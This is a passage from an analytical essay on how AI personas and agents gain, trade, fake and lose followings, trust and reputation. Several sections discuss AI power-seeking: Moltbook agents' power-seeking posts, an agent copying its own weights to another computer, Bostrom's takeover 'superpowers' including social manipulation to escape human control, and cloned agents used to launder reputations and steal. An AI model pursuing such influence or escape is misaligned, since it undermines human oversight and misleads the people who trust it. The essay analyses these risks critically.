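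In September 2025, OpenAI sometimes switched many users who had selected GPT-4o to another model. If they had reliably noticed the switches without being told, that would be strong evidence that they recognized the character. But OpenAI had already announced the system, so users who knew about it could blame it for any disappointing answer. The posts that Wu collected don't record which model wrote each answer, so we can't tell how often users were right about a switch.

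A better test would randomly divide regular users into four groups. The company would change the model for two groups and tell only one of them. It would keep the old model for the other two and falsely tell one of them that it was new. A drop in trust among users who were only told of a change would show that the label matters, while a drop among those whose model was secretly changed would show that they were reacting to how the new model behaved.

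To separate the weights from the character, researchers would also need a new model that closely imitated the old one's manner. They should measure how often people follow the AI's advice as well as how much they like it, because the protesters' attachment doesn't show that they relied on the AI's advice. The experiment would deceive people about a product they may depend on emotionally, so it would be hard to justify with users of AI companions and easier to justify with users of a spreadsheet assistant.

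### Work, advice and companionship

For practical work, trust seems to stay mostly with the product. As with Claude Code and OpenClaw, people often keep an agent and its permissions when the model inside changes. They can also check some of the results, so they can quickly come to trust the new model. This is less true of some work. Lai quotes someone who called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business, and other users had spent a long time learning how to get good results from it. For them, a new model meant lost time even if it was more capable, whether or not they thought of the old one as a friend.

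The brand probably matters most for advice that users can't check. Someone asking about a tax rule can't easily compare two models and may never learn which one answered. The warning about ChatGPT's political bias worked in this way, through the product's reputation. A company can therefore replace the model behind an advice service without users objecting, even if the new one is less reliable. We still don't have a direct test of this with regular users. Most people moved to GPT-5.2, but this is weak evidence of trust because OpenAI had made the newer models the default.

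Companionship depends much more on the character and its history with the user. The Replika and GPT-4o protests show that keeping the same name doesn't compensate users for losing a companion they knew. Users who moved their companions to Claude or Grok chose to give up the name. Some users may still care about the exact weights. One person Lee and colleagues interviewed regarded the ordinary Claude model, without an added persona, as the companion. A user like this could not take the companion to another company and would have to accept whatever Anthropic released next.

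## Who keeps the following when character, model and owner separate?

People who moved a companion from ChatGPT to Grok took its character with them. Followers of a public channel can't move its persona this way, so when the character, model and owner separate, they have to choose which to follow. VTuber fans have already faced this choice with human performers. At a large agency, the performer supplies the voice and humor, while the agency owns the character and the channel.

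### When the performer leaves

Gawr Gura, a shark girl from the Japanese agency Hololive, was the most-subscribed VTuber on YouTube. In April 2025 her performer announced she was leaving over "disagreements with management and company direction", and gave her last broadcast on 1 May. According to Tubefilter's *After Gawr Gura's split with Hololive, what's next* (2025), Hololive's owner, Cover, would keep control of the character, so the performer would probably need a new name and look to continue alone. Cover also kept the channel, which had about 4.7 million subscribers.

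That June an independent VTuber, Sameko Saba, debuted and passed one million subscribers within days. Fans widely believe she is the same performer. By custom, VTubers don't confirm their earlier roles, but the new name contains *same*, the Japanese word for shark.

Saba's one million subscribers equal about a fifth of Gura's total, but the share of the audience that moved may be different. Subscribing is free, so many people probably follow both channels, and Gura's total, built up over nearly five years, must include people who no longer watched. Gura's 2020 debut is a better comparison. She took about 40 days to reach a million subscribers, even with Hololive's publicity. If fans are right about who Saba is, the performer took much of her reputation with her, without the name, the character or the channel.

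Cover can still earn money from Gura's old videos, but it has nobody to broadcast as her unless it recasts the part. The history of Kizuna AI shows why recasting is risky. Kizuna AI, who debuted in 2016, was the first VTuber to become famous. She claimed to be an artificial intelligence, but a human actor voiced her. In 2019 Activ8, which owned the character, added voice actors to play her alongside the original. Many fans objected, and some suspected the company was preparing to replace the original. In April 2020 Activ8 revealed that the original actor was Nozomi Kasuga and made her an adviser to a new subsidiary that would manage the character.

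Activ8 owned Kizuna AI and could choose who spoke as the character, but it couldn't make fans accept the choice. Kizuna AI stopped performing in 2022 and returned on the same channels in 2025, so the owner still kept an audience through the break.

### When the performer is a file

In an AI persona, the model weights correspond to the performer and the operator to the agency. But weights can't resign, negotiate or open a new channel, and they stay where they are stored unless somebody moves, copies or deletes them. The operator therefore can't lose its performer the way Cover lost Gura's, unless it rents the model from another company. That company can retire the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and the operator then has to find a replacement.

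The account and the operator matter more to an AI persona than to a human performer because the AI can be copied. Gura has only one performer, and fans can recognize her voice. If somebody stole Neuro-sama's weights and voice settings, the copy could tell the same kinds of jokes in the same voice. Fans couldn't identify the original by listening, so they would have to rely on the account it used or on what its programmer, Vedal987, told them.

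The same problem would limit an AI agent that copied its own weights to another computer. It would keep its skills, but it would have no channel and no better claim to the name than any other copy. Its operator could also tell the audience to ignore it. It would do better with people already willing to help it move, such as the chatbot users who saved "spore" files.

Neuro-sama's audience has stayed through several changes of model since December 2022. In 2023 Vedal987 also replaced the original avatar, a free sample, with a custom one. The channel later became the most-subscribed on Twitch, so most of these fans evidently did not insist on a particular model. But the name, the account and Vedal987 stayed the same, so we can't tell which of them kept the audience. The changes were also mostly improvements, which makes them a weaker test of loyalty than the replacement of GPT-4o.

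Claude Opus 3 is closer to a performer with a following of its own. Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 and gave it a Substack newsletter, *Claude's Corner*, the next month. People who subscribe to read Opus 3 in particular would presumably object if a newer Claude model wrote the essays, even though the brand would be the same. But Anthropic runs the model and reviews and posts its writing, so Opus 3 could not take its readers anywhere else.

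### Who owns an account and its followers?

Social media companies usually treat an account as permission to use their service, and many forbid people to sell one without consent. When an employer and an employee dispute an account, courts have to decide who gets to use it. In *JLM Couture v. Gutman* (2024), a wedding-dress company and its former designer, Hayley Paige Gutman, both claimed an Instagram account with over a million followers, which she had used for her private life as well as to promote the dresses. An American appeals court ruled that ownership should be decided as it is for other property, by asking who owned the account when it was created and then whether that owner later transferred it.

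In an earlier dispute, the phone review website PhoneDog sued its former reviewer Noah Kravitz for keeping a Twitter account with about 17,000 followers. It demanded $340,000, or $2.50 per follower per month for eight months. They settled in 2012 and Kravitz kept the account, so no court decided whether the figure was reasonable.

A business's *goodwill* is the value of customers' tendency to come back. Courts distinguish goodwill that belongs to the business from *personal goodwill*, which depends on one individual. In *Martin Ice Cream Co. v. Commissioner* (1998), the US Tax Court held that an ice cream distributor's relationships with supermarket owners belonged to its founder, Arnold Strassberg, so the company could not have sold them. Strassberg had spent decades getting to know the owners, and had never signed an employment contract with the company or agreed not to compete with it.

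Larry Howard, a dentist, lost on the same question in *Howard v. United States* (2010). He had signed a contract with his own company promising not to compete with it, so the court held that the goodwill belonged to the company. Patients may have been just as loyal to Howard as supermarket owners were to Strassberg, but he had signed away the right to take them elsewhere. Both cases were about tax, and other areas of law decide who owns goodwill somewhat differently.

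An AI model can't own personal goodwill because the law doesn't treat it as a person, so any loyalty Neuro-sama earns by being funny belongs to Vedal987 or his business. Some of the goodwill is also personal to him, since most of the paying fans in Ye and colleagues' survey said they wanted to support him as well as the character. Anyone buying the channel would want him to hand over or delete every copy of the model's weights and promise not to start a rival channel.

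The buyer would need the name too. American law allows a company to sell a trademark only together with the goodwill behind it, so that customers aren't misled about what they are getting. A buyer who put the name "Neuro-sama" on an unrelated chatbot could lose the right to the name. Copyright gives less protection, because American courts require a human author. A competitor might be free to reuse jokes that an AI wrote, but not an avatar that a human illustrator drew.

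### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people talk to AI characters. According to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, independent creators made some of the characters and the company made others. The company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, went to work for Google in 2024, and the remaining employees took over ownership. The app continued without the founders, so its users were apparently not following the people who built it.

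Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and held an auction on 1 December. Its statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists two winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million for the brand, website, apps and AI models. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent license to some of the company's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

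Disney's license is non-exclusive, so Disney and the app's new owner can both use the licensed technology. The audience can't be duplicated this way and goes with the app. Users' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to Smirks and Pangs, except those of users under 18.

*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that state attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to minors. The winning bid comes to roughly $1.70 per adult American account, less than PhoneDog wanted for one Twitter follower for one month. The bid also covers the models, the brand and any accounts outside the United States, so the price of an account alone must be lower.

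The auction price is a poor guide to what a healthy company's audience is worth. Character.AI had to sell within weeks, after lawsuits accusing its chatbots of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide, and many of the accounts may be inactive. PYMNTS reported that before the bankruptcy the company had discussed raising money at a valuation of over $1 billion. The winning bid was about 3% of that. Competition still raised the price, because Smirks and Pangs had opened the bidding at $10 million.

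Few users are likely to have trusted the new owner itself. Smirks and Pangs was a day old when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. The company tried to keep its backer secret until the judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Users who stay will rely on a familiar app, and perhaps a favorite character, under an owner most of them have never heard of.

### Can a bankrupt company sell its users' conversations?

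In 2000 Toysmart, a failed toy retailer, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The case led Congress to change American bankruptcy law. If a sale of personal data would break a company's privacy policy, the court must now appoint an independent privacy expert, called an ombudsman, to advise it.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. Character.AI's privacy policy, which ConductAtlas quotes, allows the company to disclose "certain information" in connection with a "sale of company assets". According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that this policy already permitted the transfer. The Justice Department's bankruptcy official, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for an ombudsman anyway. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

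The states also set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard contract that the company drew up for bidders in November. Any such protection would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale. The law firm Spencer Fane warns in *The New Distressed Asset* that a bankruptcy sale may not override European or Californian privacy law, so a buyer could own the data but still face legal limits on using it.

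Chat histories matter more here than a toy shop's customer list did. People who moved a companion from ChatGPT had to copy their chat histories by hand, but Character.AI's buyer gets the histories for every adult account at once, along with the models that produced them. The buyer can therefore offer continuity that no rival can match, even if users don't trust it.

### A legal home for Truth Terminal

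Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, has tried to separate the bot's money from his own. ChainCatcher reported that in October 2024 he said he would move its wallet to a legal entity ("trust or similar") designed to meet the bot's needs. By January 2025 he had chosen a foundation, but CryptoRank still described handing over the bot's administration as a plan.

The choice between a trust and a foundation matters because the bot can't own anything. In a trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can take them to court if they misuse it. A chatbot can't sue, so an ordinary trust for its benefit would have nobody to enforce it. A foundation is a legal person, so it can own the wallet. It can pursue a stated purpose without a beneficiary, and its directors decide how to spend the money. Ayrey's successors could then have a duty to look after Truth Terminal, but only as far as other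 people enforced it.

The foundation's rules would also have to define what Truth Terminal is, a problem Bourdieu's rich patron didn't have when giving gifts to a friend. If the rules refer to the original weights, the money is for a model that will soon be obsolete. If they refer to the persona, the directors could replace the model with a more obedient one without breaking their promise.

### Buying somebody else's reputation

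Kreps argued that a retiring owner has a reason to stay honest if the firm's name can be sold. In *What's in a Name? Reputation as a Tradeable Asset* (1999), the economist Steven Tadelis asked who would buy such a name. In his model, some firms are more competent than others, and a firm's name is its only asset. Customers can look up a name's record but can't see whether its owner has changed.

Tadelis shows that good names will be bought and sold, and that competent firms can't be the only buyers. If customers believed that only competent firms bought good names, they would pay more to any firm that had one. Incompetent newcomers would then profit from buying names too, which would make the belief false.

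Suppose agents that earned their good records do 90% of jobs well, while newcomers do 50% well. If customers think newcomers bought one in five of the good records, they will expect an agent with a good record to do 82% of jobs well. A newcomer that buys a record is then paid as if its success rate were 82%, although it is 50%. If customers could see the sale, they would pay the buyer no more than any other newcomer, so the record would be worthless to it.

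### Selling an agent's record

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a technical standard for AI agents, makes such sales straightforward. It sets out how agents can register and collect feedback on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each agent receives a numbered token of the kind people use to trade digital art. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where customers can send it work. The blockchain records customers' feedback under the token's number.

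Whoever owns the token owns the agent's entry and can transfer it. Because the feedback is attached to the number, a buyer acquires all of it. The buyer can then edit the file to send customers' requests to a different system. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transfer does clear the address that receives the agent's payments. This protects the buyer, whose income would otherwise keep going to the seller, but customers get no similar protection because the old ratings remain.

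In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that the registered identity doesn't include the language model, even though the model can greatly change an agent's behavior. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an identity combine the operator, the model version, the wallet's powers, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behavior. A customer could then see which part had changed. Gatta and colleagues distinguish a *protocol identity*, which identifies an agent's entry in the registry, from an *economic identity*, which would show who is accountable for the agent. The registry provides only a protocol identity.

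Tadelis's result depends on hidden sales, but the blockchain records every transfer publicly, so a careful customer could ignore feedback from before the latest transfer. However, an owner can replace the model without transferring the token. An owner could also sell the company that controls the token, which would leave no trace in the registry.

The highest bidder for a good record may be someone who plans to abuse it. In the earlier example, the reputation of an agent with 12 more months of service was worth about $1,125 to an honest holder. A thief who expects a customer to entrust the agent with a single $5,000 payment could pay four times that and still profit. Kreps's argument holds for the seller until the sale, but the seller has no reason to care what the buyer does with the record.

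There may not be many records worth buying yet. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains between late January and 13 May 2026. Only 3%, 4% and 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file listing at least one service, which is roughly 12,000 agents in all. Many of the thousands of token transfers were platforms giving newly registered identities to their users. One platform's account passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 tokens it had received. These transfers show that identities can change hands, but not that anyone is paying for a good reputation.

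### Characters stored as text

The persona is the easiest part to move. Hobbyists share *character cards*, small files that contain a character's name, description, opening message and sample dialogue, often stored inside the image file of its portrait. The personal agent OpenClaw stores its personality in a plain text file called SOUL.md. Almost any language model can play the character from either kind of file, though each model adds some of its own manner.

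Anyone with the file can run the character, so having the file doesn't give anyone control of the character's following. Even if a thousand people ran the same popular character at once, its fans would still look for it on the account where they first found it. For a public persona, the account is therefore worth much more than the file.

A private companion is different because its whole audience may be one person. If that person keeps the file and the chat history on their own computer, they control everything except the weights. They can move to another model, and no company can sell the relationship.

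Character.AI's independent creators have much less control. A creator whose character has a million users can paste its description into another service in a few minutes, but the users and their conversations will go to Smirks and Pangs if the court approves the sale.

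## How easily is an AI's standing faked, damaged or lost?

Someone who copies a popular character to a new account starts with no followers, but can buy fake ones. Most fake accounts require a phone number, because websites text new users a code to check that they are people. Vendors keep thousands of SIM cards to receive these codes for their customers.

### The price of a fake following

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge to verify an account on more than 500 sites. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verification in the year to July 2025 cost an average of $0.10 on X or Instagram and $0.11 on TikTok, but $1.02 on WhatsApp. Prices also vary by country, from $0.26 in the United States to $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. The researchers'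 attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another.

Other vendors sell activity. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites a 2022/2023 report by a NATO research center, which found that €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment cost 50 times as much as a like, probably because somebody had to write it. A language model can now write comments for almost nothing, so the gap may have narrowed.

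Verifying enough new X accounts to match Truth Terminal's quarter of a million followers would cost about $25,000, at $0.10 each. But none of those accounts would have sent it the $50,000 in bitcoin it received. In the formula for a single request, fake followers increase the follower count but not the number of people reached. They are useful only if they impress real people or cause the ranking program to promote the agent's posts.

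Some kinds of standing are much harder to fake. Twitch keeps 30% to 50% of each subscription, so an operator who secretly bought 100,000 subscriptions to their own channel would lose $180,000 to $300,000 a month. A bookkeeping agent can't buy the trust of an owner who has checked its work for a year.

### When new names are free

Fake accounts also let people escape a bad record. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens when anyone can discard a name and return as a stranger. Suppose a trusted agent earns $100 a month and has one chance to steal $500 before its customers find out. If customers trust newcomers immediately, its operator can steal the money, drop the name and start again the next month with a clean record.

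If customers give a new agent no paid work for its first six months, stealing brings in $500 but loses $600 in income, so the operator does better by staying honest. Friedman and Resnick call this convention making newcomers "pay their dues". Honest newcomers also lose $600, which is the social cost in the paper's title. They prove that, in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no other convention can sustain much more cooperation as long as names are free. An entry fee would let customers trust newcomers, but it would keep out honest people who couldn't afford it. Each person could instead get one free pseudonym that they can't replace.

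Making newcomers build a good record before they are trusted is less effective with AI agents, because an operator can copy an agent. The operator can run a thousand copies, have each one spend six months doing small jobs under its own name, and keep them in reserve. A person could hardly build that many records at once. When one name is ruined, the operator switches to another and loses almost no income. Customers who catch one copy stealing have no easy way to find the others.

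The copies can review one another too. ERC-8004, the blockchain registry for AI agents, doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can use a second address to rate them. Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers whose behavior suggested that one party controlled them.

| Blockchain | Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | Rated agents with no valid feedback once those are removed |
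|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 5.5 cents | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 0.42 cents | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 0.27 cents | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A rival can destroy an agent's record as easily as the agent's owner can invent one, partly because a single extreme rating can move the overall score. Few of the ratings refer to a payment or job that anyone could check. Customers would do better to ignore these scores.

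### Moltbook's power-seeking posts

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a site like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. Agents earn "karma" from other agents' votes, and most of them run on OpenClaw. Meta agreed to buy the site in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

*Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, a study from the site's first days by the AI safety group PropensityLabs, examined whether agents that seek power become more popular. It used Google's Gemini model to classify the 1,000 most upvoted posts, and Gemini flagged 93 as power-seeking. More than half of these proposed changing the site's rules or structure to give agents more authority. Flagged posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes as unflagged ones and twice as many comments, and the agents that wrote them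 had 1.6 times as many followers. These 65 agents made up 0.52% of all agents but had received 64% of all upvotes.

These figures are weak evidence that agents can gain a following by promising power to other agents, because PropensityLabs examined only posts that were already popular. Thousands of similar posts may have attracted no votes, and the sample would not include them. The 64% figure has the same problem, because agents who write top posts will have a large share of the votes whatever they write about. One account, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts, so the result also depends heavily on a single agent.

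Votes on Moltbook are unreliable. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and found a post with 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the data. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, so silent accounts could have cast some of these votes. But one agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. The four highest-scoring posts had about a third of all the points on the site, so a few inflated scores could greatly change an average.

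The security company Wiz found that anyone could register as many agents as they liked on Moltbook. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's exposed database listed only about 17,000 human owners for its 1.5 million agents. One agent, KingMolt, had 502,223 karma and 18 followers. Until Moltbook fixed the database, a stranger could take over any account or edit any post.

Clones were common even among agents that posted. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, in 13.7% of agents. The largest group had 141 names, each made of "coalition_node_" and a different number. Senator_Tommy was recruiting for "The Coalition", but the similar name doesn't prove that the same person ran Senator_Tommy and the numbered accounts.

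The comment counts are also unreliable because a faulty ranking program kept some posts at the top of the site for more than 17 days, according to research described by The Decoder. Agents checked the site every 30 minutes by default, so they kept commenting on the same posts.

It is also unclear how much of this the agents did by themselves. OpenClaw agents wake up on a timer, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should not. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) measured this regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. None of six viral phenomena, such as the agents' invented religion, clearly began with an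 autonomous agent.

These percentages are rough. An agent could post irregularly because it sometimes had nothing to say. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the owner's Twitter profile, were unrelated to timing. Li concludes that the three signs measure different things, but the lack of a relationship leaves the timing measure with less support.

Owners can influence an agent even when it posts on a schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, the researcher Michael Riegler says the site's most prolific manipulators "were instructed to have this behaviour".

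PropensityLabs' finding therefore supports only the claim that posts a language model classified as power-seeking made up about one in eleven of Moltbook's top posts and had higher recorded scores than the others. The finding is poor evidence that agents wanted power for themselves, or that seeking power attracts willing followers. PropensityLabs also tested whether agents copied such behavior after seeing it, and found no sign that they did. Zhang and colleagues found that posts containing attacks or manipulation scored six times as high as normal ones, but that comparison relies on the same unreliable votes.

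Better identity checks would make a future study more convincing. Al Manassa reports that Meta was interested in Moltbook partly because the platform links each agent to a verified human. Owners had 88 agents each on average, and this link would help with the problem of easily replaced names only if one agent's bad record also counted against its owner's other agents.

### One failure, many copies

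An honest agent can lose its good name because of something another copy did. Suppose a human adviser and an AI both make one disastrous mistake per 100,000 clients each month. A human with 100 clients would make one about every 83 years. An AI with a million clients would make ten a month, all under the same name. If people count scandals instead of comparing rates, the AI will seem far more dangerous than the human.

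Blaming every copy of a model for one copy's failure is often reasonable, since copies with the same weights will probably fail in the same situations. People also seem to blame other companies' models, which is less reasonable. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read about an assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted its coworkers' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Some participants read that the assistant was a chatbot, others that it was a person.

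Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants were in general to behave immorally. The bad act raised the rating for chatbots from 2.74 to 3.93, and for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between these two increases could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". The AI's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of all AIs, but the human's misconduct did not affect their opinion of all humans. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as an outside group whose members are all alike. Participants also had a lifetime of evidence about humans and much less about AIs, so they may have learned more about AIs from a single story.

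Manoli and colleagues also summarize 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programs. In those experiments too, people generalized more from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one person's failure to other people. Both sets of experiments used invented stories and don't show how long the effect lasts, or whether anyone would stop using an assistant they already liked.

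If blame does spread this way, a careful company can lose trust because of a careless competitor. Shared blame would also weaken reputation as a bond, since a company that cheats passes part of the loss on to its rivals.

Polls taken in the second half of 2026, after a series of publicized AI incidents, found widespread unease. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that people trust AI's makers even less than AI itself.

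None of this shows that the incidents caused the unease. People may have been worried about jobs, or may have held the same views a year earlier. Someone can also dislike AI companies and still act on a chatbot's advice every day. To measure the damage, researchers would need to record how often the same users followed the AI's advice before and after an incident.

### Bans, rankings and switched-off agents

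An agent can also lose its standing through no fault of its own, because that standing depends on decisions by the platform and the operator. Twitch, for example, banned Neuro-sama's channel for two weeks. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote 32.1% of all comments until the platform intervened, after which their share fell to 0.5%. Few people would object to that intervention, but a platform can do the same to an agent with real admirers.

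Moltbook also removed many agents by accident. After the security breach, it shut down for about 44 hours and canceled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li found that 75.4% of the agents that had seemed autonomous never reappeared during the study. Some would probably have stopped anyway, but those with inattentive owners had no way to log themselves back in.

A change in ranking is harder to notice. People choose which agents to follow, but on most large sites a program decides which posts they see. The agents whose posts spent 17 days at the top of Moltbook owed much of their prominence to a fault in that program, and would have lost it as soon as somebody fixed the fault, even though their follower counts would have stayed the same.

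Disclosure rules matter most when standing depends on hiding something. Labeling a message as AI-written hardly affects how persuasive it is, but a label showing that one person owns 88 agents would make the agents' agreement much less impressive. Such rules are hard to enforce. For example, X now shows an account's country of origin, but many of the vendors in the Cambridge study sell a way around it.

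An operator can end an agent's career by switching it off, or by losing interest and no longer running it. This seems to have happened to many of the agents on Moltbook. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch and had fallen by more than 90% by October. An agent that gained thousands of followers there in February could still have had them all listed on its profile in October, though hardly any were still running to read its posts.

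## How does social capital compare with money and compute?

An agent can use its audience only while somebody pays for its compute, so the abandoned agents on Moltbook can no longer use theirs. Money and compute are the resources AI risk researchers discuss most, so they are a good standard for judging how much power an AI gains from an audience.

| | Money | Compute | Social capital |
|---|---|---|---|
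| How generally do others accept it? | Almost everywhere, though some banks and shops block AI agents | It suits any computing task, and the holder can rent it out | Only people who know the agent or its record respond to it |
| How fast does it grow? | It can arrive in a day | As fast as suppliers have chips available | An audience can form in days, but trust usually takes months or years |
| Does using it consume it? | Yes | Each hour passes, but the chip remains | Honest use can increase it |
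| Can the holder move or hide it? | Cryptocurrency is easy to move | Small amounts are easy to move, and large amounts are hard to hide | A following is hard to move, but private reliance is hard to see |
| Who can take it away? | Courts, banks and thieves | The owner of the chips | Platforms, operators and the audience itself |
| What does an AI need to hold it? | Someone else's bank account, or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet | Usually a customer with a contract | No legal standing, but usually an operator's account |

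Money is the most general of the three, but less so when an AI spends it. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) describes a new Wallet feature that lets ChatGPT's agents buy things for users. Agents can also pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a steady value. But Amazon and JPMorgan block such agents, according to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026).

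Money can't always buy compute quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 suppliers had no chips left to rent on demand, and customers with chips kept them even as prices rose.

Trust usually takes longer to build up than money or compute. Jia Tan needed more than two years to earn the right to publish XZ Utils. But an AI can build many relationships at once, because a company can copy it for the price of the compute, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. Even if each user takes a year to stop checking an AI's work, a million users could stop in the same year.

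Nobody can confiscate trust in quite the way a court can freeze a bank account or a cloud company can switch off a customer's servers. Someone who takes over an online account can post from it but can't make people believe the posts.

An AI has no legal identity, so a bank account or cloud contract has to be in somebody else's name. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from the payments company Ant International that agents can use within set permissions. Gordon's *'Know your agent'* (2026) reports that banks and card networks are developing ways to verify who or what is spending money. A cryptocurrency wallet needs only a secret key, which an agent could hold by itself. Users can start trusting an AI without any formalities.

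### The price of compute and attention

Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to run AI models, cost between about $2 and $12 an hour in November 2026. The median was near $3.39, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published by a company that rents out the chips. At that price, running one chip for a month costs about $2,500. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists $5.97 an hour for prepaid blocks of time on Amazon's cloud. The price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

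Estimates of the price of reaching an audience vary more. The average price of a thousand views of a Facebook advert is $4.82 in a figure cited in PPC Land's *ChatGPT ad CPMs drop to $25 as OpenAI races toward global auction*, $18.20 for American audiences in Shopify's *Facebook Ads Cost*, and $20.59 worldwide in Superads' *Facebook Ads CPM Benchmarks*. These averages come from different groups of advertisers, so the range is more informative than any one of them. At Shopify's figure, showing an advert to 250,000 Americans, about as many people as followed Truth Terminal, would cost around $4,550, enough to rent an H100 for nearly two months.

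Reaching people inside a chatbot costs more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that OpenAI charged $60 per thousand views when it launched adverts in ChatGPT, and PPC Land reports that the price later fell to $25. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* now recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI doesn't show adverts to users on its Plus, Pro or business plans, so advertisers can't pay to reach them this way.

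*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared the cost of attention with the cost of compute. The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation therefore cost about $3.63 in advertising and about $0.05 to run the model. An AI that people already talk to would avoid the advertising cost, which was nearly 99% of the total.

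The researchers estimated that winning one extra vote with the chatbot would cost $74, or between $48 and $53 if people were paid to take part, compared with $100 for ordinary video adverts. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect in real life, while the adverts would keep only 1%, the lowest guess among 12 experts. With the experts' median guess of 14%, a vote won through video adverts would cost about $7.

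### What each resource can buy that the others can't

Compute lets an operator run more copies of an AI, make it think for longer or train a new model. Even a rich or popular agent can't do any of this until somebody supplies the chips. An agent with money can hire an organizer, pay a fine or rent an office, and the people it pays don't have to like or believe it.

Trust gets people to believe something without checking it. An advertiser can buy a labeled space below a ChatGPT answer, but the answer itself may influence users more because it is what they came for. Trust also gets an agent permission to act unsupervised, which goes beyond permission to spend. As Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." For example, a user can give an agent $500 for a flight without trusting it to decide whether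 the trip is worth taking.

Compute can sometimes substitute for trust, because a capable model can persuade strangers by argument, as the anonymous AI did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But the AI has to persuade each person separately, and someone who accepts its argument about a charity may still refuse to share a bank password.

### Bostrom and Carlsmith on social influence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes their uses. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control and win support, economic productivity to make money, and hacking to steal money and hardware. The guide adds that one superpower can replace another. For instance, an AI could get human researchers to improve it if it were extremely manipulative,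 or if it had ordinary social skills and a lot of money.

Bostrom's social manipulation superpower is a skill, whereas social capital is the reputation, audience and trust an AI has accumulated. An AI can be very persuasive before anyone has heard of it, and a popular chatbot may be bad at changing minds. Bostrom's argument therefore only indirectly supports the idea that a following would make an AI powerful.

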